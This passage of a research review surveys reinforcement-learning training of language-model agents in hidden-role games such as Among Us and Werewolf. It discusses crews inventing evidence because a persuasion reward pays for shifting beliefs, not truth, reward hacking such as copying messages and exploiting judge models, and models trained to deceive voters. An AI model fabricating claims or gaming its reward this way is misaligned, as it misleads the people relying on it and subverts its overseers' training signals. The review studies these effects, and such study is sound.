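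The researchers' sample discussions also show that a player's vote could contradict its messages. In one discussion, only Orange, Purple and the imposter, Pink, are left. Pink accuses Orange, and the researchers say Pink convinced Purple to vote Orange out. Yet Purple calls Pink the imposter or the killer in both of its messages.

After a few iterations, the crew's win rate against imposters trained to beat it settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. Training new imposters against the crew, or new crews against those imposters, changed the rate little. The crew improved most at the start. After training only against the frozen listening model, it already did far better against a specially trained imposter than the untrained crew did.

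This is good evidence that the crew was not relying on a simple code that an imposter could learn to copy, but it doesn't prove that the crew was hard to exploit in general. The imposters used the same small model and method, and part of their reward was for lowering beliefs whether or not this helped them win. A larger model, or one trained only to win, might have found a weakness that these imposters missed.

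### Evidence that nobody saw

The crew also said false things, often making up evidence to get the right player ejected. In one published discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green says the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says it also believes Red is the imposter. Red is indeed the imposter, and the group votes Red out.

The speaking reward allows this because it depends on what the crew believes about the imposter, not on whether the message was true. Green's story was false in every detail except the killer's name, but if it made the others more confident that Red was the imposter, it would have earned Green as much as a true account with the same effect.

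The reward can even make a false story more profitable than an honest opinion. Suppose Yellow thinks there is a 60% chance that Red is the imposter and a 20% chance for each of two others. Green trusts Yellow but has seen nothing, and gives each of the three a probability of one third. Yellow could say honestly that it suspects Red, and Green might then adopt Yellow's probabilities. If Red is the imposter, Green's belief in the truth rises by 0.27, and if not, it falls by 0.13. On average, Yellow earns

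$$0.6\cdot(0.6-0.333)+0.4\cdot(0.2-0.333)\approx 0.11.$$

Now suppose Yellow says instead that it saw Red kill somebody. Green raises Red's probability to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each. The average reward is

$$0.6\cdot(0.8-0.333)+0.4\cdot(0.1-0.333)\approx 0.19.$$

Yellow would earn even more, 0.27 on average, by making Green completely certain. The speaking reward rises linearly with Green's belief, so whenever Yellow considers one player the most likely imposter, it earns the most on average by exaggerating as much as Green will accept.

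A reward based on the logarithm of Green's belief would remove this incentive. Yellow would then earn 0.15 on average for its honest opinion and only 0.04 for the invented sighting, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. But this reward still wouldn't require Yellow to tell the truth, since an invented story would earn just as much if it left Green 60% sure.

The false stories help in the short run, but they make real evidence less valuable. If half of all reported sightings are genuine and the rest come from crew members whose hunches are right 60% of the time, a reported sighting is right 80% of the time. Green learns from the listening loss to give reports about that much weight, so a player who really did see Red kill somebody can make Green only about 80% sure. A crew trained this way loses some of the advantage that a witness brings in the simple model.

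It is less clear that crew members know their statements are false, which lying in the strict sense requires. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether the false statements result from the models' small size and poor memory or would persist in larger models. The confusion over who was dead in Green's story looks more like poor memory, or imitation of the game's descriptions, than planned deception. The reward can reinforce an invented statement even if the invention wasn't deliberate.

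Tests of much stronger models suggest that size doesn't solve the problem. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 play 270 games similar to Among Us, with five crew members and one imposter on a map of ten rooms. A program split each message into claims and checked them against the game's log. Human checkers reviewed 200 of these claims and found one error.

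Of the crew's claims about where players had been or whom they had seen, 15.1% contradicted the log. Of their accusations, 45.0% had some support in what the accuser had seen, 43.4% followed another player who had already named the same suspect, and the remaining 11.5% had neither kind of support. GPT-5.5's crew had the highest win rate, at 81%, but 16.4% of its claims about places and sightings were false, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.7's crew, which won 74% of its games.

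None of these models had trained on the game with a speaking reward, and their crews had little reason to mislead one another, so most of their false claims were probably mistakes. Crews can therefore give false evidence without any reward for persuasion, which makes it harder to blame the reward for what Sarkar and colleagues saw. The best test would be to count false claims in otherwise identical crews trained with and without the speaking reward. If the reward encourages invention, crews trained with it should make more false claims, especially about players who really are imposters.

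Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a reward for persuasion can make a model more influential without making people's beliefs more accurate. In the crew's case, beliefs about the imposter do become more accurate, but the statements that produce them need not be true. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness as future work. A checker like Yuan and colleagues' would make this possible in a game, since it could reduce a speaker's reward for each claim that contradicts the log. It would not penalise omissions, and it could not check statements about which the log contains no evidence.

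## Is winning or losing a good enough reward for language models?

If a game rewarded players only for winning, and not for individual messages, a speaker would have no direct incentive to exaggerate. Players would also have to discover for themselves whether lying helps, so any lying they learned would be better evidence of emergence than lying learned under a reward for changing beliefs. But it is hard for a model to learn which of its messages were good from a single number it receives after the last vote. Three groups of researchers tried this reward with language models in 2026, and their results seem to disagree.

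### What one result can teach

In nine-player Werewolf, eight players are left to speak after the first night, six on the second day and four on the third. If each of them speaks twice a day, the game contains 36 messages, and the only feedback on all of them is a single win or loss. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a model using software tools, where one mistake on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

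Counting wins is a slow way to measure how much a message helps. Suppose a kind of accusation raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. You would need about 800 games with the accusation and 800 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. A reward based on the message's immediate effect on votes, like the speaking reward, would usually require far fewer games.

GRPO shows the problem clearly. In each group of eight games that He and colleagues ran from one deal, every message in game $g$ got the same advantage,

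$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_g$ is the result of that game, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight results. If the model wins two of the eight games, every message in those two gets an advantage of +1.73, and every message in the other six gets −0.58. A foolish accusation in a winning game becomes more likely, and a shrewd one in a losing game becomes less likely. These errors should average out over many games, because foolish accusations lose more often than shrewd ones.

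If all eight games end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that deal. This happens in fewer than one deal in a hundred for a model that wins half its games, but in about two deals in three for a model that wins 5%. A weak model therefore learns slowly when its only reward is for winning or losing.

Jiang and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that one side wins a zero-sum game however badly both sides play. If two teams write nonsense, training still rewards the winners' nonsense. The rules may also favour one side. If imposters win 70% of games and training compares every result with an overall average of 50%, it will tend to reward an imposter's messages just because an imposter wrote them. *SPIRAL* (2025) and *MARSHAL* (2025), which train one model to play both sides of simpler two-player games, compare each result with the average for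 the same role. With this method, an imposter's win would count as +0.3 and a crew member's as +0.7. This removes the bias, but training still rewards the winners' bad play when both teams play badly.

### One model in every seat

Jiang and colleagues ran a Werewolf experiment with their system, OMAR. A single copy of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, controls every player. Each turn, it writes messages for all living players at once, so the players respond to what the others said in the previous turn.

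GRPO doesn't fit this arrangement because the players in one game are not making separate attempts at the same task. Comparing each player with the group's average would mean comparing Red with the crew members Red was trying to beat. Jiang and colleagues therefore use PPO and its critic. But ordinary PPO would treat a player's whole game as one long string of words and pass the final reward back through all of it, which gives noisy estimates of what each word contributed.

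OMAR assigns credit to whole turns first. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the critic's prediction from one of the player's turns to the next or, for the last turn, the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. The turn's advantage is

$$A_t=\delta_t+d\,\delta_{t+1}+d^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $d$ is a number below 1 that makes later changes count for less.

Suppose Red speaks three times. The critic predicts a reward of 0.5 at the first turn, 0.3 at the second and 0.8 at the third, and Red's team then wins and earns 1. The changes are −0.2, +0.5 and +0.2. With $d=0.9$, the three turns get advantages of 0.41, 0.68 and 0.20. The second turn gets the most credit because the predicted reward rose sharply after it, but the first turn also gets credit even though the prediction fell after it. If Red's team had lost and earned 0, the advantages would have been −0.40, −0.22 and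 −0.80, so the final result still determines whether each turn in this example gets a positive or negative advantage.

OMAR then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn's message and spreads it over the words in the same way. This keeps the calculation for each word short, but it depends on the critic, which has to learn from the same wins and losses.

OMAR gives each player on the winning side a reward of 1 and each player on the losing side 0, but players who leave the game early get only 75% of their reward. The reward therefore depends on survival as well as winning. If the imposters win, one who left early after drawing suspicion to save a partner earns less than one who survived to the end. Imposters survive mainly by staying hidden, so the discount makes concealment a little more valuable than it would be under a pure reward for winning.

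The imposters' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model. Jiang and colleagues do not say clearly which model played the crew. If they used the same setup as in their other experiments, the trained model faced the original one in 100 games, and the rise is about two and a half times its standard error. The rise is probably real, but part of it may come from the expert games that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Those games came from *Multi-agent KTO*, which trains Werewolf players on single responses sorted into good and bad. Jiang and colleagues don't give a separate win rate for the model after this imitation stage. In He and colleagues' experiments, imitating good games alone raised a similar model's win rate from 33% to 57%.

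The evidence about what the imposters learned has a similar gap. Like the figures for concealment, those for misleading the vote (43% against 26%) and supporting partners (41% against 32%) compare surviving imposters with eliminated ones. A model that had learned nothing could produce such differences, because its imposters would vary in how well they hid, and those who hid well would survive. Suspicion could also be the cause, since an imposter whom everyone already suspects has little chance to pose as the Seer. To show that training increased concealment, Jiang and colleagues would have needed to compare how often imposters concealed themselves in the same deals before and after reinforcement learning.

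### Winning with bad messages

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In OMAR, the models sent messages that no human player would write, such as copies of other players' lines. These habits spread when they happened to appear in winning games. Jiang and colleagues report that without countermeasures, training failed easily and produced little of value.

As one countermeasure, the researchers trained the model to imitate the expert games, which gave it good habits to start from. They also used the GPT-5 filter, which also checked whether each message sounded natural for a player, contained at least some reasoning and followed the right format. A message that failed had its turn-level reward set to zero, so it got no credit from a win. The researchers stopped training when too many messages failed the check, or when the model's choice of words kept becoming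 more random.

A model in training can learn to exploit the judge model that rewards it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the model learned to raise its scores from a judge with 3 billion parameters by writing very long replies, repeating text word for word and offering several alternative lines in brackets. A length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5 should also be harder to exploit than the small judge, and in OMAR it can only withhold credit.

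The filter may matter more than its modest role suggests. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of self-play, in which a model invents tasks and then learns to solve them. A strict filter on which tasks entered the training data kept training stable with every reward tested, and no reward kept it stable without the filter. This fits the result of He and colleagues, whose self-play had no judge and collapsed, though a Werewolf discussion is very different from a set of tasks.

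So OMAR's imposters did not learn from winning alone. The human games supplied moves such as posing as the Seer, and the filter excluded whatever GPT-5 rated unnatural. The filter would probably have rejected the blank lines that Sarkar and colleagues' crews used as a code. But neither the human games nor the filter specified when the model should lie or whom it should blame in a particular game. At most, the reward for winning selected, from a range of human-like moves, the ones that worked.

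### Winning as the only reward

Zhang and colleagues tested a win-or-lose reward without these aids. They trained a single agent, which changed roles from game to game, and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if not. They don't describe training it to imitate good games first.

In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, where players use clues to find a murderer, it peaked at 0.75 and ended at 0.50. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it began. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole of training. The best result came from Secret Hitler, where players elect governments that pass policies. The reward averaged 0.61 and ended at 0.63.

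The Werewolf player's peak may have been luck rather than a good strategy that it learned and then lost, and part of the fall may have been luck too. Most of these peaks and end points are close to multiples of 1/8, as they would be if each point on the curve averaged only eight games. If so, a player with an even chance of winning each game would score 7/8 or better about once in every 28 steps. The Werewolf curve shows no lasting improvement, but it is weak evidence that a reward for winning can't teach the game.

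The Assassin in Avalon did learn from the win-or-lose reward alone. When Zhang and colleagues kept the learner in a single role throughout training, the Assassin's reward rose steadily, while the results for Merlin, an ordinary crew member and an ordinary imposter remained noisy. The Assassin's guess about Merlin ends the game, so the reward comes right after the decision that earned it. The trained Assassin wrote less and less, often just agreeing briefly with the others during missions, and saved its effort for the guess. Since the game and the reward were the same for all four roles, this supports the idea that the delay between decision and result makes learning hard.

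### Rewarding the parts of the game

Zhang and colleagues next rewarded particular skills. For role prediction, a model read part of a game and named the hidden roles, and its reward depended on how many it got right. To test persuasion, they trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a helper who knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf's side. The Minion chose an innocent player to blame and earned a reward if the others voted for that player and not for the werewolf. The table shows how much each model improved.

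| Model | Accuracy in naming the werewolves | Rise in votes for the Minion's chosen target | Rise in the werewolf side's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% to 65% | 11.8 points | 16.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47% to 65% | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% to 44% | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 29% to 50% | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-7B | 29% to 38% | 28.7 points | 48.0 points |

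All five models got better at identifying the werewolves. In four separate runs with one setup, they improved by 15 to 36 points, so the gain did not depend on a lucky run. The models also got better at identifying players' teams in Avalon, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 55% to 78%. Its starting score of 55% is poor, because a model could score 60% in a five-player game with two imposters by calling everybody crew.

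Training improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at Avalon most at the later missions, when there was more evidence to use. Before training, its accuracy fell from 58% at the first mission to 48% at the second and 41% at the third. After training, it scored 71%, 85% and 80%. If it had only learned to format its answers correctly, its accuracy should have risen by similar amounts at every mission.

Gains in persuasion were less predictable, ranging from 2 to 29 points across models and from 7 to 26 points across four runs with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. So the ranking of the models in the table could easily change if Zhang and colleagues trained them all again. Messages grew longer in all four Qwen2.5-7B runs, though DeepSeek-7B improved far more with only a moderate increase in length.

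The Minion is rewarded for turning votes against somebody it knows to be innocent, so its success is not emergent deception. The result shows that a small model can learn to do this when rewarded for it. The voters never learned to resist, so some Minions may have found a weakness specific to those voters. Because the reward depends only on how the others vote, it does not show whether evidence, confidence or repetition persuaded them.

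A second test of persuasion gave steadier results. In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the learner and then voted again. The learner earned a reward if the second vote matched its aim, and more if its message had moved votes in that direction. With training, the group's decision matched the learner's aim 11 to 21 points more often across all five models. Comparing the two votes largely removes the problem of assigning credit, because only the message comes between them.

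### A crew that wins nearly every game

Zhang and colleagues then combined these rewards in complete games, with one network playing the whole crew. It earned rewards for identifying roles, for getting other players to vote as it intended and for useful events such as voting out a werewolf, but not for winning itself. It lost rewards for badly formatted answers or for revealing information that the rules kept secret.

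In Werewolf, the crew's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% with six players, and from about 10% to at least 95% with nine. In Avalon, a side trained the same way went from winning almost no games to winning between 65% and 75% of them.

These results are far better than those for winning alone, but the rewards were not the only difference. The whole crew learned in these games, whereas only one player learned in the earlier ones, and a single player has less control over the result. The intermediate rewards are also closely tied to winning. A Werewolf crew wins by voting out all the werewolves, so a reward for each werewolf it votes out is a reward for partial progress towards a win. Zhang and colleagues would need to train the whole crew on wins and losses alone to find out how much the intermediate rewards contributed.

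The werewolves in these games did not learn. A crew can reach a win rate near 100% by finding mistakes that its opponents never correct, and opponents that learned might have made the crew's success temporary. To check whether the crew had only adapted to one opponent, Zhang and colleagues had the trained nine-player crew play 100 games against each of nine language models. Its win rate was lowest against Kimi-K2.5, at 72%, and highest against Qwen3-4B, at 96%. It won 94% of games against Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B.

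So the crew's skill was not limited to a single opponent. But in every game, a single network played all the crew members, and a different model or an untrained one played the werewolves. Crew members who share a network also share a way of speaking and arguing, so a werewolf played by any other model could stand out by sounding different. The crew's role predictions scored between 0.52 and 0.64, where 1 means naming exactly the right werewolves, so the crew had not found an infallible way to recognize werewolves by their style. Replacing one crew member with another model, or letting the trained network play a werewolf, would show how much a shared style helped.

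Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete nine-player games. The evaluators saw everyone's roles and the crew's private notes, but were not told which games came from the trained crew. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for overall quality rose from 1.43 to 2.52. The average for reading other players rose from 1.35 to 2.25, and for strategy from 1.21 to 2.38. In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained crew scored higher in 42, lower in 7 and the same in the rest.

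These improvements are clear, but even the trained crew's averages are below the middle of the scale. Its play was only slightly more human-like, at 2.00 compared with 1.64, and that difference could be due to chance. It still made repetitive accusations and changed its suspicions abruptly. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as human, but one of their checks excludes games in which the language model Qwen3.7-Plus was both an opponent and an evaluator. At least some of the ratings therefore seem to come from a model, which would make them weaker evidence of how people would judge the crew.

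### Why the answers differ

A month later, He and colleagues got a much better result using wins and losses as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two word games with hidden roles. The model first learned to imitate 292 games that stronger models had won. It then trained with reinforcement learning in one seat at a time. Its reward depended on the final result, with a penalty for messages that the game could not parse, and no judge graded what it said.

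Its win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B was 33% before any training, 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised its win rate only to 42%. A repeat of the main run also reached 81%, and ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 75%. With the same recipe, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters went from 49% after imitation to 81% after reinforcement learning, and a larger one with 32 billion went from 61% to 82%.

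Winning and losing can therefore be a good enough reward, at least for beating a fixed opponent. The table compares the three attempts.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, reward for winning only | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation beforehand | Games by human experts | None described | Games won by stronger models |
| Seats that learned | All, on both sides | One, in changing roles | One, on either side |
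| Opponents | The same model | Fixed models | Fixed Gemma-3-27B |
| Check on messages | GPT-5 filter and early stopping | None described | Penalty for unreadable messages |
| Result | Imposters' win rate up from 55% to 72% | No lasting gain in Werewolf | Win rate up from 57% to 81% |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The main learners in the two successful attempts had 4 billion parameters, and the models Zhang and colleagues trained had 4 to 14 billion. Which side learns doesn't seem to matter much either. Jiang and colleagues report a gain only for imposters, but He and colleagues found gains on both sides against Gemma. Across six games, three of which the model had never trained on, the crew's win rate rose from 44% to 61% and the imposters' from 52% to 74%. The filter can't be essential, because He and colleagues got these gains without one. It may be necessary only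 when one model plays every seat, because a bad habit then appears on both sides at once and no sensible opponent punishes it.

That leaves imitation, which both successful attempts used and Zhang and colleagues apparently did not. A model first trained to imitate good games already writes usable messages, so reinforcement learning only has to choose among them. Imitation also raises the starting win rate, so fewer deals are useless for training because every attempt at them ends in defeat. This benefit is probably smaller, since at the 23% win rate where the Avalon learner started, all eight attempts at a deal would fail only about one time in eight.

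The number of games may matter just as much. He and colleagues played 288 games for every update, enough to detect small advantages that batches of eight would miss, and about 52,000 over the 180 updates of the main run. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations, which would require repeating their training once without the imitation stage and once with far fewer games. Their results show that a reward for winning works after an imitation stage and with many games, though it is easy to use badly, as Zhang and colleagues' results show.

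Even the successful training taught the model to copy earlier messages more often. Near-copies of something already said in the same game rose from 19% of the model's messages after imitation to 52% after 120 updates of reinforcement learning. Copying helped the crew because players who repeat the same accusation tend to vote together. In one Werewolf game, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three crew members repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. All four then voted out a werewolf and went on to win, so training would have rewarded every copy.

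Imposters copied too, which made them sound like the crew. Near-copies of an opponent's speech rose from 2% of their messages to 45%, then fell to 3% by update 240. They weren't directly rewarded for this, and it matches the imitation that imposters should use in theory, but the rise is weak evidence that they had learned to hide. The crew were copying at the same time, and a model that has learned to repeat its teammates could easily repeat its opponents as well.

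Training for longer also made the model better at the games it practised and worse at others. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the three training games but fell from 54% to 45% on the three unfamiliar ones. In Resistance, an unfamiliar game that is Avalon without the special roles, the share of missions the imposters sabotaged fell from 98% to 60%, and their wins fell from 52 out of 60 games to 27. He and colleagues reported the model from update 180 as their main result because it did best on the unfamiliar games, so its 54% there is probably slightly too high. The repeat run's win rate on the unfamiliar games fell from 51% after 60 updates to 38% after 180, although by then it was as good as the main run at the games it had practised.

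## How are players trained to hold up against new opponents?

Most of the win rates so far come from games against opponents that the player had trained with. He and colleagues tested their model against Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in its training. Reinforcement learning had helped both sides against the training opponent, Gemma-3-27B. Against Qwen3.8-27B, the crew's win rate still rose from 41% to 57%, but the imposters' win rate stayed at 37.5%. With 360 games on each side, a gain for the imposters of more than about 7 points would probably have shown up.

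The imposters seem to have learned how to beat Gemma but little about deceiving other opponents. Their earlier training, in which they imitated games won by stronger models, did carry over to Qwen3.8-27B, raising their win rate against it from 27% to 37.5%. Qwen3.8-27B may also be harder to fool, since untrained imposters won only 27% of games against it, compared with 46% against Gemma. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game between a hider and a seeker, where training improved play against familiar opponents but how well the skill transferred depended on the role.

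### Codes, habits and familiar opponents

Players that learn together can come to rely on signals that only they understand, like the code of silence that Sarkar and colleagues broke with a frozen crew member. He and colleagues also found that a model that controlled a whole team during training won 80% of the games it had practised, about the same as one that controlled a single seat among frozen partners, but it did less well at unfamiliar games. The whole-team model may have come to rely on private signals too, though to a lesser degree.

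Language models also have habits that an opponent can exploit. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, GPT-4 played 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. It wrote every time that it should choose each move with a probability of one third, but it chose rock more often than that. An opponent who always played paper would win most games against it.

Opponents can also exploit predictable play in Werewolf. On the first night, the imposters have no reason to prefer one victim over another, so they should choose at random. A prompted model tended to kill Player 0. The Doctor, a crew member who can save one player each night, could exploit this by always saving Player 0.

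A player trained against opponents that never vary may learn their weaknesses and little else. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a remedy called policy-space response oracles. The designer keeps a pool of policies, trains a new one against a mixture of them, adds it to the pool and repeats. Because each new policy faces a mixture of opponents, it gets little reward for a trick that works on only one of them.

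### A small network that chooses

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning* tackles habits by separating the choice of strategy from the writing. Its "strategic language agent" plays seven-player Werewolf with two imposters, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. It makes each decision in three steps:

1. A language model sorts what it knows into facts, probable truths and probable lies. It rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10 and treats statements from anyone above 6 as probably true. It also guesses each player's role and cites its evidence.
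2. The model proposes several actions. For speeches, it writes one proposal at a time and must make each strategically different from the earlier ones.
3. A small network gives every proposal a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Only the small network learns. It represents the situation as a list of numbers $o$ and each proposal as a list $c_i$ of the same length $d$. The probability of choosing proposal $i$ is

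$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(o\cdot c_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(o\cdot c_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

If three proposals have scores $o\cdot c_i/\sqrt{d}$ of 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Because the proposals are inputs, the network can score a sentence that did not appear in training.

During training, the agent plays with current and past versions of itself and with language models that follow fixed styles, three for each side. The past versions help because a player that only learns to beat its latest self may forget how to beat an older one.

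Training removed some of the habits. The imposters' choices of first victim became almost evenly spread. The Doctor saved itself on the first night 94% of the time, up from 62%, which makes sense because it doesn't know whether any other player is an imposter.

Against copies of the finished agent, the full method won 30% of games as crew and 70% as imposters. When the language model chose among its own proposals, it won 23% and 61%, almost the same as the 22% and 61% it won when it proposed only one action. Proposing more actions therefore made little difference without a trained network to choose between them.

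The evidence that varied training partners help is weaker. An agent trained only by self-play won 26% of its games as crew and 66% as imposters. Both figures are 4 percentage points below the full method's, which is about the size of the uncertainty reported for each.

### Choosing when to be honest

Jin and colleagues trained a policy for One Night Ultimate Werewolf that chooses only the tactic for each speech. The six tactics are honest and deceptive versions of giving evidence, accusing somebody and defending somebody. A language model first estimates the players' roles, then the policy picks a tactic, and the language model writes a speech to match.

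Playing new games with a language model was too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning, so Jin and colleagues trained the policy on recorded games between GPT-4 players. The policy learns a value $Q(s,z)$, the result it expects from tactic $z$ in situation $s$. The danger is that it will overrate a tactic that nobody tried in that situation, because no new game can correct the mistake. Their method, conservative Q-learning, therefore adds the penalty

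$$\log\sum_z \exp Q(s,z)-Q(s,z_{\text{rec}}),$$

where $z_{\text{rec}}$ is the tactic in the record. Suppose there are only two tactics, and the recorded one has a value of 0.2 while the untried one has a value of 0.9. The penalty is 1.10. Lowering the untried tactic's value to 0 reduces the penalty to 0.60. The policy thus learns to favour tactics that the records support, which also limits how far it can depart from GPT-4's style of play.

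Jin and colleagues then put one learner in a five-player game with four other language-model players. The learner wrote its speeches with Gemini, so the policy had to work with a different model from the one in its training records.

| How the learner chose its tactic | Win rate among Gemini players | Win rate among GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 70% | 50% |
| Language model's own choice | 62% | 37% |
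| At random | 37% | 32% |
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |

The trained policy did best in both groups. But each figure comes from 30 games and has a standard error of about 9 points, so the policy's lead over the language model's own choice could be due to chance. When whole teams used the policy, the crew gained more than the imposters. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the rules already let imposters win often.

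### Solving a simplified conversation

The strategic agent can say only what its language model proposes, and Jin and colleagues had to invent their tactics by hand, which they name as a major limitation. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, derived the tactics from the model's own speech and then retrained the model. Their method, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), repeats a cycle:

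1. A language model, Llama-3-8B, plays every seat and writes several different candidates for each speech.
2. A program turns the speeches into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters, separately for each role. Each cluster counts as one move.
3. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind DeepRole, finds a good strategy for this simplified game.
4. Training makes the language model more likely to write speeches from the clusters that the strategy favours. It uses direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of speeches and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other.

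(The paper says that speeches with lower regret are better. By its own formula, a higher regret means that a speech would have done better, so this is presumably a slip.)

The retrained model then produces new speeches and new clusters. In one cluster from the first round, imposters accidentally admitted that they were werewolves. This cluster later disappeared, and new ones appeared in which imposters posed as the Seer and invented results, or defended a partner and turned suspicion on someone else. By the last round, the Seer had learned to ask all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

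Over three rounds, the imposters' win rate rose from 54% to 63% and then 73%, and the crew's from 18% to 23% and then 27%. The opponent was always the final version of the same system, so these figures show progress within one family of players, not how well the system handles unfamiliar opponents. The final version also won more often against this opponent than the strategic agent did, by 4 percentage points as imposters and 2 as crew, but differences this small could be due to chance over 100 games.

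Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested LSPO independently in *CaM-Wolf*. They rebuilt it on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and played 50 games per side against each of two prompted models. Against Qwen2.5-72B itself, LSPO's win rate was 10 percentage points higher than the untrained model's as crew and 6 points higher as imposters. Against GPT-4o, which played no part in its training, the gains were 6 and 2 points. None of the four gains is much larger than its standard error.

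### Experts and a pool of different models

*Multi-agent KTO* (MaKTO) trains a language model on decisions and speeches together. The researchers first collected 331 Werewolf games from 17 experienced players, who wrote down their reasons for each night action, speech and vote. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, then learned to imitate both the reasons and the decisions.

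The imitating models then played in games with randomly chosen partners and opponents. The paper gives two slightly different lists of this pool, but both include GPT-4o and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. From these games, the researchers took 20,000 single steps and labelled 12,000 good and 8,000 bad, using three kinds of test:

- *Rules* judged night actions and votes. It is good to poison an imposter, for example, and bad for a crew member to abstain.
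- *Votes* judged speeches by their effect. An imposter's speech was good if the others did not vote the speaker out and bad if they did. A Seer's speech was bad if more than half of the crew voted for the Seer.
- *A checking model* such as GPT-4o marked speeches as bad if they contradicted known events in the game.

An imposter's success at avoiding suspicion is therefore not emergent here, because the labels reward it directly.

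The training method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only a label for each step, whereas direct preference optimisation needs pairs of answers to the same situation. Let $r$ be the logarithm of a response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and let $z_0$ be a measure of how far the model has drifted overall. Training increases

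$$v=\begin{cases}0.7\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{for a good response}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{for a bad one,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ sets how sharply $v$ changes. Take $\beta=1$ and $z_0=0$. Doubling the probability of a good response raises $v$ from 0.35 to 0.47, and doubling it again raises $v$ only to 0.56. The shrinking gains discourage the model from putting everything on a few approved responses.

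In nine-player games, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged a 61% win rate across seven models including itself, and 63% against the other six. Its win rate against them ranged from 51% against a smaller model that had only imitated the experts to 88% against GPT-4o-mini. The imitation-only model of the same size averaged 55%, so the second stage of training added about 6 points. Several of these opponents had been in the training pool, so the tournament is a poor test of play against new opponents.

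In a more informative comparison with self-play, the researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the same number of labelled steps. One model's steps came from games with the pool, and the other's came from games against a copy of the imitation-only model.

| Opponent | Win rate after training with the pool | Win rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 44% |
| An agent that combines a trained policy with a language model | 45% | 29% |
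| The imitation-only model | 52% | 62% |
| Each other | 50% | 50% |

Compared with training against a pool of opponents, self-play produced a player that did better against the model it had practised with but worse against two others. The two players were evenly matched against each other, so testing only that matchup would have missed these differences. The researchers also noticed that models trained without a pool coped well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or more than three did. GPT-4o was in the pool, so some of the advantage of pool training may come from practice against that particular model.

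A change of rules also weakened MaKTO against GPT-4o. Its win rate fell from 65% to 46% when the researchers replaced the Guard, who protects a player each night, with the Hunter, who can shoot somebody on leaving the game. Its average win rate was still higher than the imitation-only model's, at 56% to 51%. The game was not entirely new, though, since 134 of the 331 expert games had included a Hunter.

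### Games against people

People are the clearest case of new opponents because none of these systems trained against them. The study of the strategic agent recruited 160 people and compared different players in one seat of a seven-player game, with people in the other six.

| Player in the seventh seat | Win rate as crew | Win rate as imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 29% | 54% |
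| Strategic agent | 36% | 67% |
| Another person | 38% | 66% |

The agent did about as well as an average recruit, even though the others knew which player was the AI. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a standard error of about 5 points. The agent's lead over the prompted model is nearly twice the standard error of the difference for imposters, but only about equal to it for crew. One player also matters more to the imposters, because it is half of their team but only a fifth of the crew.

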